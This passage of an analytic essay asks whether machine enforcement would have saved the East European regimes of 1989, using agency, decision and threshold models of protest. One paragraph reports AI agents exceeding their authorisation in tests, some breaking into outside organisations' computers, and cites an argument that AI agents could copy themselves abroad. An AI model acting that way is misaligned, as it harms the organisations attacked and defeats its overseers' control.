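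The army changed sides partly through refusal and partly through obedience. Soldiers in the squares were letting people climb onto their vehicles before any order reached them, but most units withdrew because a general with lawful command over them told them to. Machines in Bucharest under the defence ministry's command would have gone back to barracks as well, so Ceaușescu would have needed machines that took orders from him alone.

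By the usual count, 942 of the 1,104 deaths came after Ceaușescu fled. The army had joined a new government, the National Salvation Front, and rumours of loyalist "terrorists" led soldiers and armed civilians to shoot at each other for days. At Bucharest's Otopeni airport on 23 December, soldiers opened fire on three trucks of Securitate troops who had come to reinforce them, killing about forty. In 2019 Romanian military prosecutors charged the Front's former leader, Ion Iliescu, over the later deaths, which they blamed largely on false alarms spread by the new authorities.

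### Why enforcers hold back

Ceaușescu faced what economists and political scientists call an agency problem, in which one person (the principal) relies on another (the agent) who has his own interests and whose efforts the principal cannot fully observe. *Strength in Numbers* (Dragu and Gieczewski, 2024) formally models this problem between rulers and their security services, with the Stasi as one of its two main examples.

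In their model a ruler with wealth *W* gives the service a budget *B*. The service spends an amount *S* on protecting him and keeps the rest. The regime survives with probability α*S*, where α measures the service's competence. If the regime falls, the service loses a share γ of what it kept. It therefore chooses *S* to make (*B* − *S*)(1 − γ + γα*S*) as large as possible, and the answer is

*S* = *B*/2 − (1 − γ)/(2αγ),

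or zero where this is negative. The smaller γ is, the less the service has to lose from a change of government and the less it spends on preventing one. Even a service that would lose everything (γ = 1) spends only half its budget on protection, since it needs to keep something worth protecting.

The ruler sets the budget with this in mind. For a ruler with wealth of 1 and a service whose competence is known to be 1, the model's formulas give the following results.

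| Share of its gains the service loses if the regime falls | Budget the ruler chooses | Regime's chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 0.50 | 25 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 0.63 | 19 per cent |
| 60 per cent | 0.83 | 8 per cent |

A less dependent service costs more and protects less. Dragu and Gieczewski conclude that a large security budget can be a sign of weakness, and note that the Stasi grew throughout the 1980s. If a machine force spent its whole budget on protection, the ruler would still choose a budget of 0.50, but his chance of survival would be 50 per cent, twice what the most dependent human service could give him. The numbers are illustrative, but within the model the gain comes entirely from removing the agent's interests.

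It is less certain that the model applies to 1989, because it is about officials who divert money, not militiamen who stay at home, as some did in Leipzig. Dragu and Gieczewski also cite one case of disobedience from a book by the journalist John Koehler. On 8 October, they write, Honecker and Mielke ordered "Plan X", the arrest and detention of large numbers of people, and local Stasi offices ignored Mielke's instruction to begin.

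Plans for such a round-up existed. Auerbach (1995) traces the Stasi's planning for isolation camps back to the early 1960s and notes that the final decision lay with Honecker, as chairman of the National Defence Council. But Hertle's description of Mielke's order of 8 October mentions alerts, reserves and pistols, not mass arrests. The story of the ignored round-up order rests on Koehler's account and needs better evidence before it is treated as a case of refusal.

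The more useful part of the model is γ, what an enforcer stands to lose. Conscripts in Timișoara or Leipzig would lose little if the government fell, while secret policemen would lose a great deal. Paine's *Crafting the Dictator’s Military* reaches the related result that forces personally loyal to a dictator have more reason than professional soldiers to repress ordinary challengers, because they expect to do worse under anyone else. Yet Jäger, a career Stasi officer with a lot to lose, raised the barrier anyway, so what an enforcer stands to lose is only part of the explanation.

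A soldier's decision also depends on what he expects his colleagues to do. He is safe firing alongside everyone else if the regime survives, but he may face a trial or the crowd if he fires after the others have stopped. Dragu and Gieczewski list Scott Tyson's *The Agency Problem Underlying Repression* (2018) among several studies of coordination between rulers and their agents. This seems to have happened in Bucharest, where large numbers of soldiers switched sides within a few hours once Milea's death convinced them that others would. A machine's actions need not depend on guesses about what other machines will do, so this kind of sudden collapse is the one automated enforcement would be most likely to prevent.

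### Where refusal made the difference

| Event | What enforcers did | Part that refusal played |
|---|---|---|
| East Berlin, 7–8 October | Beat and detained protesters | None |
| Leipzig, 9 October | Stood aside on orders, with much of the militia absent | Commanders had reason to fear it |
| Bornholmer Strasse, 9 November | Jäger opened the crossing without permission | Decided the timing |
| Prague, 17 November | Beat the students | None |
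| Timișoara, 17 December | Fired on the crowd | None at first |
| Bucharest, 22 December | Withdrew and changed sides | Decided the outcome |

Romania was the only country where enforcers brought down a government by refusing to keep defending it, and by then the government had already lost control of Timișoara. In Leipzig the commanders knew that part of the militia was missing, but in Hertle's account they gave way mainly because of the size of the crowd. Fear that their men would refuse orders probably made them more cautious. Machines would have been most useful to the regimes in these two cities.

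In East Berlin, Prague and Timișoara, police and soldiers beat or shot protesters, and larger protests followed each time. Machines would have done roughly the same, or perhaps worse.

### Would machines have obeyed?

This assumes that machines carry out orders. The legal scholar Scott Veitch doubts that autonomous AI would, and argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. These states control people through threats and loyalty to the nation or the party. An AI agent, meaning a program that carries out tasks on its own, cannot be frightened with prison, and any loyalty it displays is simulated. It can also copy or move itself across borders, and other people can hack it.

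Veitch's argument is theoretical, and it only partly fits the machines a regime would want. Officers need threats and loyalty because they have interests that may conflict with their orders. A machine successfully built to follow orders would need neither, but its designers may not succeed. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that AI agents running on their models had gone beyond what they were authorised to do, in some cases by breaking into outside organisations' computers during tests. These were general-purpose systems working on computer tasks, and riot-control machines might be much simpler and more predictable. Still, the reports show that leading developers cannot yet guarantee that a capable system will stay within its instructions.

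These failures differ from refusal because the agent exceeds its authority, whereas a militiaman who stays at home does less than his orders require. The four colonels who added private visits to the travel rule also exceeded their authority, and they helped to open the Wall. A machine that did the same could be as dangerous to a dictator as a policeman who disobeyed. Hackenberg's order in Leipzig allowed force if marchers attacked his men or public buildings. A machine would have had to decide whether a thrown bottle or a push against a cordon counted as an attack, and a wrong decision could have caused the massacre he was trying to avoid.

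Machines would also fail together. Suppose Leipzig's 8,000 men are divided into 80 units of 100, each with an independent one in ten chance of refusing. The commander can expect to lose about eight units and still have a force. If 80 machine units run the same software, with a one in ten chance of a serious fault, the average loss is the same, but he will usually lose none of them and one time in ten he will lose all 80. Human refusals are not really independent, as Bucharest showed, so the contrast is less sharp in practice. But soldiers usually waver for hours or days before they change sides, which gives a leader some warning, and a fault in shared software might give him none.

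## Why most leaders never gave the order to shoot

In the autumn of 1989, Ceaușescu was the only one of the six leaders known to have ordered his forces to fire on a mass protest. In the other five countries, soldiers had no known order to refuse, and nobody fired mostly because of what leaders decided in party meetings and in their offices.

Leaders had four kinds of reason not to order their men to shoot. They might fear that the men would refuse, which would leave the leaders worse off than if they had never given the order. They might expect the men to obey but fear the consequences, such as larger protests or a Western boycott. They might not want to kill people. Or they might prefer to surrender power on negotiated terms that protected them, which could leave them free and even able to compete in elections.

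With automated enforcement, leaders would not have had to fear that troops would refuse to shoot. They might also have been less reluctant to kill, since they would not have had to ask nineteen-year-old conscripts to do it. But automated enforcement would not have reduced their debts or ended a boycott, and it would not have made the offer of a safe exit less attractive in itself.

### A model of the decision

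Let *p* be the chance that the enforcers obey, *V* the value to the leader of staying in power after a successful crackdown, and *L* his loss if he gives the order and they refuse. *C* is the cost to him of using force whatever the result, including his reluctance to kill. *E* is what he expects from leaving on agreed terms. He orders force if

*pV* − (1 − *p*)*L* − *C* > *E*.

Suppose *V* is 100, *L* is 200 and *C* is 40, so the left-hand side is 300*p* − 240. A leader who values his exit at 30 orders force only if *p* is above 0.9, so he holds back if he thinks his men have an 80 per cent chance of obeying. If he had machines that were certain to obey, force would be worth 60 to him and he would order it. But a leader who values his exit at 70 would still leave.

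| Value of the exit (*E*) | Chance of obedience needed before he orders force | Would certain obedience be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| −100 (he expects prison or death) | 0.47 | Yes |
| 0 | 0.80 | Yes |
| 30 | 0.90 | Yes |
| 70 | None is high enough | No |

The first row resembles Ceaușescu's position. He had no opposition to negotiate with and little reason to expect mercy. A leader in that position will gamble on soldiers who are about as likely to refuse as to obey. Machines matter most in the middle rows, where *V* − *C* is greater than *E* but the leader doesn't act because he doubts that soldiers will obey.

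These numbers are invented, and small changes to them can reverse the result. If successful repression kept the leader in power only briefly, *V* might be 60 instead of 100. Force would then be worth 20 even with perfect obedience, less than an exit worth 30. But if *V* stayed at 100 and machines halved *C* to 20, force would be worth 80, more than an exit worth 70. It is hard to know whether machines would lower *C* that much. Giving an order to a machine may feel less like killing, but a leader who uses police can tell himself, and later a court, that the commander on the spot decided to fire. He loses that excuse with machines.

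### Krenz and the ban on firearms

East Germany's leaders issued written orders against shooting. On 13 October, four days after the great march in Leipzig, Krenz flew to the city with Streletz to meet the local emergency command. They expected 120,000 to 150,000 people at the next march. Streletz recalls drafting order 9/89, which banned firearms, on the flight home, and he and Krenz took it to Honecker the same day. Honecker also had Streletz ask General Snetkov, who commanded the Soviet forces in East Germany, not to move troops around Leipzig, Halle, Dresden, Potsdam and Berlin for a few days, and Snetkov agreed.

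Krenz issued similar orders after he took over from Honecker. Streletz describes order 11/89, of 3 November, as the one for the demonstration on Berlin's Alexanderplatz the next day, where the leadership expected up to a million people. He has probably conflated it with the order of 1 November, whose title, in Chronik der Mauer's *NVR-Befehl Nr. 10/89*, refers to the capital. The clause he quotes from order 11/89 made the use of firearms in connection with demonstrations "grundsätzlich verboten". In ordinary German this can mean "absolutely forbidden", but lawyers use *grundsätzlich* for a rule that allows exceptions. The ban also appeared in local instructions, including an order by the Halle district command that year, according to an entry in Archivportal-D's *Befehl 2/89 des Vorsitzenden der Bezirkseinsatzleitung Halle*.

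Streletz says the military leadership believed that political problems needed political solutions, but he has good reason to present himself as a man of peace. Krenz's record does not suggest a general horror of killing either, since he had publicly defended the Chinese government after it crushed the protests in Beijing that June. According to Chronik der Mauer, when Honecker suspended shooting at the border in April, the leadership partly feared that the country would lose its creditworthiness in the West. The border guards had been obeying their orders, so this was a fear of the consequences of successful force.

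Streletz gives another reason for the ban on shooting. He thinks a single shot at the border on the night the Wall opened could have set off a catastrophic chain reaction. Leaders who rely on human forces have to worry about soldiers who fire without orders as well as those who refuse to fire. A machine would not panic as a conscript might, so Krenz could have used limited force with less risk of an accidental massacre, and that might have tempted him to use more force. But he ordered his soldiers not to shoot, and machines given the same order would also have held their fire.

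Krenz was also offered help from Soviet troops. Snetkov told Streletz that his forces were always ready to help the East Germans, and Klein, who writes on the East German army, reports that Krenz's leadership firmly refused several such offers. Soviet soldiers had no relatives in Leipzig and no career to protect in a new Germany, so they were probably more likely to obey than East German conscripts. Refusing their help is the closest any leader in 1989 came to refusing automated enforcement. The comparison is imperfect, because Snetkov could hardly have sent his troops into Leipzig without Moscow's permission, and Krenz may have known that the offer was worth little.

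Klein adds that East German law had no provision for a state of emergency and that the constitution forbade using the army at home. Streletz agrees about the law. But the law can't have been the main restraint, because the police plan for Leipzig on 9 October included army companies.

### The debate in Prague

Czechoslovakia's leaders came closer to choosing force, and left better evidence of why they didn't. The army had helped crush demonstrations in August 1969, on the first anniversary of the Soviet invasion, and the emergency plans the state drew up after 1968 remained valid until the regime fell. In November 1989 the army had 200,000 soldiers.

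Miloš Jakeš, the party leader, first turned to the People's Militia. On 19 November, two days after the police beat the students, he sent local party secretaries a teleprint telling them to have the militia ready to keep "enemy forces" out of the factories. According to the commentary by the Center for History and New Media, he believed the party could keep power by force if necessary. But local militia units were unwilling to act against students, according to World History Commons' *Teleprint from CC CPCz to First Secretary CC CPS*. On 23 November, police and militiamen occupied the state television building but left by evening, the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported.

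Meanwhile Václavík, the defence minister, ordered the army to prepare an operation called "Response" to suppress the demonstrations. Its units were on standby from 24 November, according to Tomek in *Czechoslovakia and its Armed Forces in Times of Change*. That day the Central Committee, the party's governing assembly, held an emergency meeting. Václavík proposed putting the army, police and militia on alert and taking over the mass media by force. No other member supported him.

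Ladislav Adamec, the prime minister, told the same meeting why he opposed force. *Speech by Premier Ladislav Adamec at an extraordinary session* records him setting out two choices. The party could stop all protests and prevent the coming general strike, "even at the cost of extensive use of extraordinary means, including force", or it could make concessions. He accepted that force might calm the streets for a while but thought the situation could then explode again, with more unpredictable results. He said the beatings of 17 November had already radicalised young people and united different groups against the government. He also warned that other socialist countries would no longer back a crackdown and that Western ones might impose a political and economic boycott.

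In the published minutes, Adamec never said that soldiers might refuse. He argued as though they would obey and the trouble would come afterwards, so machines that guaranteed only obedience would not have resolved any of his objections. But his silence may not mean he trusted the army, since it would have taken courage to tell a hall full of officials, including the defence minister, that it was unreliable. Tomek writes that few other officers shared Václavík's communist convictions, and in an official poll of 1987 only 56 per cent of citizens thought the army had high morale and discipline.

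Adamec also expected concessions to leave the party in government, or close to it, so in terms of the model he put a high value on *E*. He told the Central Committee that most people had no reason to oppose socialism and that the party need not pay "too high a price" if it could mobilise its members. He might have judged the offer differently three weeks earlier or three months later.

The next day the Central Committee declared that it would not use force except against threats to life and property or to the foundations of socialism. That exception was wide enough to cover almost anything the protesters wanted. But on 30 November the new leadership told the army's senior officers that the situation at home and abroad left only a political solution. Tomek, drawing on an official inquiry, adds that the party's leaders had realised they had no clear support from Moscow.

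The inquiry has its own limits. President Havel set it up in September 1990, after the first free elections, and Maskalík (2013) published its report in *Správa komisie prezidenta ČSFR na prešetrenie činnosti ČSĽA v novembri 1989*. Its eight commissioners took about a month and relied partly on interviews with officers, who had good reason to play down what they had been ready to do.

#### Urbánek's signature

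Karel Urbánek, a little-known official and former railway dispatcher, replaced Jakeš that same night. He later claimed that he had prevented a bloodbath. Deník N's *Příslib kompromisu nestačil* (2019) quotes his 2005 account that his signature alone would have sent tanks and militia into Prague and the regional capitals, and supersonic aircraft over the demonstrations. He said that people around him pressed him to sign, and that he could have done so at least until parliament abolished the party's constitutional "leading role" on 29 November.

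Urbánek said he refused to use force because he thought it could have kept the regime going for a month or two, perhaps three, but the regime would then have collapsed, isolated and without an ally in Europe. He did not think that was worth a single human life. He had also accepted the job on the condition that nobody would use force.

This is the clearest statement of reluctance to kill by any of the leaders, but it also includes a belief that killing would fail. If force gains only three months, *V* is tiny and a leader needs few scruples to reject force. The historian Matěj Bílý told the newspaper that Urbánek greatly overrates his own importance. In Bílý's view, only Jakeš's leadership could have ordered force, and it judged that events in neighbouring countries had ruled this out. Moscow had also made clear that it did not want violence and had the means to stop the army from acting.

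If automated enforcement could have changed the decision in Prague, it would most likely have done so between 19 and 23 November. Jakeš was still in charge then and prepared to consider force, but the militia he was counting on was reluctant. After 24 November, the people making decisions had reasons not to use force even if their orders would be obeyed.

### Hungary chooses to negotiate

Hungary's leaders hardly had to consider an order to shoot, because the party had decided to share power before large crowds forced it to. From autumn 1988, at least three groups of experts were preparing options for the Central Committee. One group, under the agricultural reformer Pál Romány, worked out five options and rejected keeping power by force as unfeasible. Automated enforcement would have met that objection if the group doubted that soldiers would obey, but not if its concern was Hungary's debts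 or Moscow.

The party leader, Károly Grósz, was not a natural democrat. In November 1988 he warned a party rally of "white terror", a reference to the anti-communist reprisals of 1919 and 1920. When he met Gorbachev in March 1989, he still considered the 1956 uprising a counter-revolution, and Gorbachev agreed. In the record published by the National Security Archive (1999), Gorbachev also insisted that foreign intervention in socialist countries must not happen again, though he said change must not endanger socialism.

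The Central Committee had already accepted a multi-party system in February. Opposition groups formed a common front in March so that the party could not divide them, and in June the two sides agreed on rules for talks. Under these rules, the party would give up some of its power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1989). Grósz opened the talks on 13 June in front of television cameras. He told viewers that the party wanted a peaceful transition to representative democracy with competing parties, according to the transcript of the National Security Archive's *Opening Full Session of the National Roundtable Negotiations June 13, 1989* (1999).

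Hungary's leaders expected to compete well. The *Minutes of the Meeting of the Hungarian Socialist Workers’ Party* (Wilson Center Digital Archive) show the party's executive discussing on 24 July whether to hold elections in September or wait until November, as a party that thinks it might win would do. In the spring of 1990 its successor won about 11 per cent of the vote. In the model, an exit is worth what leaders expect from it when they decide, and Hungary's communists overestimated theirs. The Bulgarian party, by contrast, won its first free election.

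#### Would the offer still stand if the state had machines?

Leaders who negotiate their exit have to believe the deal will hold. Czechoslovakia's communists tried to keep some protection by refusing, at the end of November, to give up the party's property, its workplace branches or the People's Militia. The Center for History and New Media interprets this as an effort to secure the best possible place in the new order. In December the opposition movement, Civic Forum, dropped its demand for a civilian defence minister. As the Los Angeles Times (1989) pointed out, this would leave the army's chain of command intact, so the old regime's officers would still run the army.

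An automated force would offer no such protection. Whoever took over the government would also take over the machines, and a new president could use them to arrest the old Politburo without anyone's cooperation. Communist leaders who understood this would value their exit less, perhaps much less, and would have more reason to fight. None of the sources on 1989 discusses this, and other guarantees, such as an amnesty or asylum abroad, could outweigh it. Still, machines could make a leader more willing to use force both by raising *p* and by lowering *E*.

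Some leaders had more to fear from losing power than others. Urbánek was out of work for nine months, could not get his old railway job back, and went into business buying apples for juice. Krenz eventually went to prison for deaths at the Wall. Zhivkov was arrested within three months of his fall.

### Who would command the machines?

In East Germany and Bulgaria, the leader's colleagues removed him before he had to decide whether to order shooting. On 17 October Willi Stoph, the East German prime minister, opened a Politburo meeting by proposing Honecker's dismissal. Everyone present voted for it, including Honecker, and the Central Committee confirmed it the next day. Krenz, who had helped to organise the vote, succeeded him as party leader, but parliament did not elect him to Honecker's other post, chairman of the National Defence Council, until 24 October.

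For six days, Honecker kept formal authority over the armed forces although he no longer led the party. With human forces this hardly mattered, since the generals knew who was now in charge. Machines that accepted orders only from the council's chairman would have remained under Honecker's control. He had joined in the vote that removed him and showed no sign of wanting to defy it, but his colleagues could not have been sure of that beforehand.

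The Bulgarians who plotted against Zhivkov were openly afraid. In June 1988 Zhivkov tried to make his son Vladimir minister of culture, but the Politburo refused. The Los Angeles Times (1989) described the refusal as an early sign of an alliance between the foreign minister, Petar Mladenov, and the defence minister, General Dobri Dzhurov. The prime minister, Georgi Atanasov, and Andrey Lukanov, who ran foreign trade, joined them later.

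On 24 October Mladenov resigned in a letter to the Central Committee. The immediate cause was a rude telephone call from Zhivkov about a lunch with the American ambassador. In *Letter from Foreign Minister Petar Mladenov to the Bulgarian Communist Party*, Mladenov accused Zhivkov of leading the country into a deep economic and political crisis and leaving it in "the same pigs' trough" as Ceaușescu's regime. He urged the party to follow the Soviet Union. Mladenov also wrote that Zhivkov would stop at nothing to protect his power, and did not rule out physical retribution against himself or his family.

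Zhivkov never gave the order to shoot. He met the Soviet ambassador, Viktor Sharapov, several times between 6 and 9 November, and on the 9th he submitted his resignation to the Politburo. BTA's *November 10, 1989* reports that he had been promised he could stay on as head of state, and that the conspirators broke the promise the next day. *32 Years Ago Today* (Yordanov, 2021) describes demonstrations in Sofia that month, at first about the environment and then about political reform. But it was members of his own leadership who removed Zhivkov, and one of them commanded the army.

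The effect of automated enforcement on these two removals depends on who would have controlled it:

| Who can give the machines orders | Likely effect on the removal of a leader |
|---|---|
| The leader personally | Colleagues would need his consent or a way to disable the machines |
| Whoever holds a particular office | The vote works, but only once the office changes hands |
| The defence or security minister | That minister decides whether the plot succeeds |
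| The Politburo jointly | A majority can still remove him |

Dzhurov's role suggests that machines under the defence ministry would have made the Bulgarian plot easier, because he would not have needed to find out whether any colonels were still loyal to Zhivkov. Mladenov's fears would have been much more realistic if Zhivkov had personally controlled the machines. But Zhivkov probably could not have obtained that control by then, since the Politburo would not even let him appoint his son to run the theatres. He might have obtained it years earlier, when his position was stronger.

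The model shows why control of the machines matters. Suppose Honecker valued his exit at 30 and Krenz, who was younger and hoped to lead a reformed party, valued his prospects without a crackdown at 70. With human forces that have an 80 per cent chance of obeying, neither man orders an attack. With machines, force is worth 60, so Honecker orders an attack but Krenz does not. Colleagues who want to avoid bloodshed must then remove the leader before he acts, which they can do only if he does not have sole control of the machines.

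## Whether machines would have kept the crowds at home

If machines had carried out a leader's order to use force, he would still have needed people to stay at home afterwards. Fear had kept them there for decades. In June 1953 the authorities crushed a revolt by about 500,000 East Germans. As Lohmann (1997) points out in *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?*, the country had no mass demonstration after that until 1989. Many people disliked the government in those years, but each of them could see that almost nobody else was protesting.

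### How a crowd grows

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, explained how such a calm can end suddenly. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must join a riot before he will. The threshold depends on what he hopes to gain and what he risks, and the risk of arrest falls as the crowd gets bigger.

Granovetter imagined a hundred people in a square, but ten are enough. Suppose their thresholds, the number of others who must be protesting before each will join, are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The person with threshold 0 starts alone, the person with threshold 1 joins him, and so on until all ten are protesting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the first person still starts but nobody joins him, even though the two groups have almost the same opinions.

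If punishment were certain, everyone's threshold might rise by one. The thresholds would then run from 1 to 10, so nobody would go first. This is the best case for automated enforcement, because a small increase in fear prevents the whole protest.

The result changes if some people would protest alone even at a higher risk. We can give them negative thresholds, which measure how much extra punishment they would accept.

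| Thresholds of the ten people | Number who protest |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 0 |
| −2, −2, −2, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 10 |
| The same group, all thresholds raised by two | 10 |
| The same group, all thresholds raised by three | 0 |

In East Germany, many of the early Leipzig protesters had applied to emigrate. Applicants often lost their jobs, so they had less to lose than their neighbours.

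It also matters when the machines arrive. Suppose one person has a threshold of 0 and the other nine have a threshold of 1. If machines raise every threshold by one before anything happens, nobody protests. But if all ten are already in the street, each sees nine others, more than the new thresholds of 1 and 2 require, so they all stay. Machines that appeared in the summer of 1989 might therefore have prevented crowds that they could not have frightened away in late October.

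### Hidden opinions

Kuran (1991), in *Now out of Never*, argued that Eastern Europeans who hid their dislike of their governments misled everyone, themselves included, about the chances of an uprising. The governments looked invincible, but opposition could grow very quickly once enough people lost their fear of speaking openly.

The mathematics is in an earlier paper, Kuran (1989), *Sparks and prairie fires*. Let *x* be a person's private opinion, from 0 (wholly for the government) to 1 (wholly for the opposition), and let *S* be the share of people he expects to support the opposition in public. He gains from being on the same side as many others, and he pays a psychological price for lying about what he thinks. In the simplest version, supporting the opposition is worth *S* + *x* to him and supporting the government is worth (1 − *S*) + (1 − *x*). He therefore joins the opposition when

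*S* ≥ 1 − *x*.

Someone with an *x* of 0.7 waits until three people in ten have joined. If the state imposes a penalty worth 0.2 on open opponents, he waits until *S* ≥ 1.1 − *x*, which for him is four people in ten. Ten people whose private opinions run from 1 down to 0.1 have the same thresholds as in the first example, 0 to 9. The penalty raises each threshold by one.

This assumes that the penalty leaves private opinions unchanged. But if the punishment makes people angrier and raises every *x* by 0.1, the thresholds go back to where they started. Whether machines would have deterred East Germans therefore depends on whether their fear would have grown faster than their anger.

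Models like this also have to specify whom people watch. The essay *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (2012) points out that people probably care more about what their friends do than about what strangers in a distant city do. In East Germany, churches provided some of these personal ties. Berliner Zeitung's *Peaceful Revolution* (2025) reports research finding that pastors' personal contacts formed a nationwide network. Robots on Leipzig's ring road would not have directly affected what people told each other after a prayer service.

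### Leipzig, Monday by Monday

The Leipzig marches grew quickly. The table shows the usual estimates of their size, along with each marcher's risk of arrest if the police could make 500 arrests in an evening, a figure invented for illustration.

| Monday in 1989 | Estimated number of people | Risk of arrest with 500 arrests |
|---|---|---|
| 4 September | 1,200 | 42 per cent |
| 25 September | 5,000 to 8,000 | 6 to 10 per cent |
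| 2 October | up to 20,000 | 2.5 per cent |
| 9 October | 70,000 | 0.7 per cent |
| 16 October | 120,000 | 0.4 per cent |
| 23 October | 250,000 | 0.2 per cent |
| 6 November | more than 300,000 | less than 0.2 per cent |

The crowd estimates are rough. For 25 September, Museum in der Runden Ecke's *September 25, 1989* gives about 5,000 people and The Local gives 8,000. For 9 October, the Los Angeles Times reported an estimate of 50,000 at the time, but later accounts such as Kudascheff's *A milestone for freedom* (2014) give 70,000. German History in Documents and Images' *Monday Demonstration in Leipzig (October 23, 1989)* gives 250,000, nearly half the city's population of about 530,000, though many marchers came from elsewhere.

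Machines could have taken away this safety in numbers. Cameras and face recognition could have recorded everyone in a crowd of 70,000 for later punishment. But prisons could not have held them all, and dismissing them would have emptied factories that were already short of workers. In the narrow case, human managers and judges would also have had to impose the penalties, and some of them might have been marching too.

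Lohmann (1994), in *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, offers another explanation of why the marches mattered. She studied 42 Monday demonstrations in Leipzig, which came in five waves between 1989 and 1991, and treated them as an informational cascade, in which people learn from what others do. Each East German knew about his own bad experiences with the state but not how common they were. In her account, large marches revealed some of this information, and the regime could not survive once it was public. The marches then shrank because they had less to reveal.

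On this account, a march matters most when it is bigger than people expected and ordinary citizens come as well as known activists. On 16 October the official news agency and the main television news reported the Leipzig march, so people who had stayed at home learned about it too. Machines could have kept a march small enough that people learned little from it. But if the machines had fired on the marchers, people would have learned more about the regime from the shooting than they could from any march.

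Lohmann's explanation is hard to prove. Opp, Voss and Gern (*Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution*, 1995) surveyed 1,300 Leipzig citizens at the end of 1990. Many said they had believed their own participation would make a difference. Lohmann objects that the respondents knew by then that the protests had succeeded, and might have answered differently if the protests had failed.

Opp, Voss and Gern also say that no group organised the gathering of 9 October. If so, arresting organisers in advance would not have stopped it. The pastors' network makes this less certain, since the police could have arrested the pastors or closed the churches, but doing so would have given people another reason to protest.

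### When violence brings people out

The Leipzig authorities had already tried force before the marches became large. On 4 September, Stasi agents tore down banners that called for "An open country with free people", according to Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!* Courts then sentenced many activists to several months in prison, which led to solidarity protests across the country. The police used violence again and made more arrests on 18 September, but the next Monday's crowd was several times the size of the one on the 4th. Dale, in *Who were 'the people'?*, quotes a marcher who walked into the crowd alone: "I saw police but felt no fear."

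Crowds also grew after the beatings in East Berlin and Prague and the shootings in Timișoara. This does not prove that violence caused the growth, because in the same weeks East Germans were leaving in large numbers and following events abroad. The Nation's *History Didn’t Bring Down the Berlin Wall—Activists Did* argues that the demonstrations drew energy from Solidarity's election victory in Poland and the marches in Hungary. Moderate violence clearly failed to stop the protests, but it is harder to say how many people it brought out.

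Violence on a much larger scale has worked. Decades of quiet followed the suppression of the 1953 revolt. More recently, *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes how Iran's government survived protests by millions of people in January 2026. Its street cameras had not prevented the protests, and it relied on live ammunition and foreign militias. The death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

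We can extend a small model in Lohmann's 1997 essay to compare fear with anger. Ten people each value a change of regime at 1, and at least three must protest to bring it about. Each person's cost of protesting is a random number between 0 and 1 that only he knows. He protests if the chance that his protest will decide the outcome exceeds his cost. The model has three equilibria: one in which nobody protests, one in which each person protests with a probability of about 4 per cent, and one in which that probability is about 28 per cent. The same people with the same grievances could therefore be quiet for years and then rebel.

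If everyone who protests is certain to face an added penalty, both patterns with protest disappear once that penalty exceeds about 0.11. Machines that punished reliably could therefore keep people at home with quite mild punishments. But if brutality makes people value a change of regime at 2 instead of 1, the penalty has to exceed about 0.40, more than three times as much.

A leader with machines would therefore have had two ways to avoid a backlash. He could have made punishment mild but nearly certain, or killed so many people that fear outweighed anger. The second is simpler for a machine, but Czechoslovakia's Adamec and Urbánek expected it to fail after a while.

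### The people who left

Police at home could do nothing about East Germans who were already abroad. Hungary began to let them cross into Austria on the night of 10 September, and more than 10,000 crossed within three days. Others climbed into the grounds of the West German embassy in Prague, and at the end of September the East German leadership agreed to let them go to West Germany by train. About 344,000 people moved from East to West Germany in 1989, roughly 2 per cent of East Germany's population.

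The Albert Einstein Institution's *Nonviolent Struggle and the Revolution in East Germany* names mass demonstrations and mass illegal departure as the two key causes of the regime's fall. The two also reinforced each other. The exodus prompted more people to protest openly at home, according to the Museum in der Runden Ecke's *October 2, 1989*.

Machines on the East German border could have stopped people from travelling to Hungary, but human guards could have done the same if the government had ordered it. On 3 October the government closed the border with Czechoslovakia, and the guards enforced the closure. The next night thousands of people fought the police around Dresden's main station, hoping to board the refugee trains as they passed through. The closure gave people who could no longer leave another reason to protest.

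The East German government reopened its border with Czechoslovakia on 1 November, and tens of thousands left by that route within days. The Czechoslovak leadership complained, and the travel rule that Schabowski announced on 9 November was partly meant to solve this problem. Automated guards would have helped only if the leadership had been willing to lock in the whole population again, including its own supporters, who also took holidays in Hungary.

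Machines in Hungary would not have changed this either. The Hungarian government chose to open its border, so its machines would have opened it.

### What the Stasi knew

If machines could not deter a crowd, they might at least have warned the government that one was coming. But East Germany already had an extensive warning system. Besides its full-time staff, the Stasi had about 189,000 unofficial informers in 1989, according to its files, though some historians think the files overstate the number. Staff and informers together made up about one in every 60 inhabitants.

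The Stasi knew the opposition well. On 1 June 1989 it reported to the leadership that there were about 160 opposition groups with some 2,500 active members, about 60 of whom it considered the hard core. In September it sent a frank report on why people were leaving, with reasons including shortages of goods, poor services, travel restrictions and officials' indifference to complaints. At a meeting on 31 August, Mielke asked his district chiefs whether another 17 June, the date of the 1953 revolt, was about to break out. One assured him that it was not, and that the Stasi was there to prevent it.

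The Stasi understood why people were unhappy, but it counted activists. Most of the people who marched in October were not activists. Kopstein, in *Workers' resistance and the demise of East Germany*, writes that security services had generally infiltrated and controlled Eastern Europe's intellectuals very well, but that intellectuals were a small part of society. He argues that over the long run it was workers who resisted, mostly without putting their demands in political terms. An informer in a discussion group would have learned little about these workers.

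The leadership also did little with what it learned. Honecker said after his fall that he had never paid much attention to the Stasi's reports, because he could find the same things in the Western media. He was seriously ill from July and away from work for much of August and September, and his colleagues put off important decisions. Above all, the reports described problems that policing could not solve. Solving them would have required the party to let people travel, which it was unwilling to do, and to supply them with better goods, which it could not afford.

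### Would better surveillance have helped?

Several writers expect artificial intelligence to make surveillance much more effective. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Democracy Dies in Data Centers* argues that it will help regimes isolate, distract and watch citizens, and automate violence against them. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI can strengthen a regime, especially when the state wants to confirm a suspect's identity. They are much more doubtful about systems that search a whole population for people who might become dangerous.

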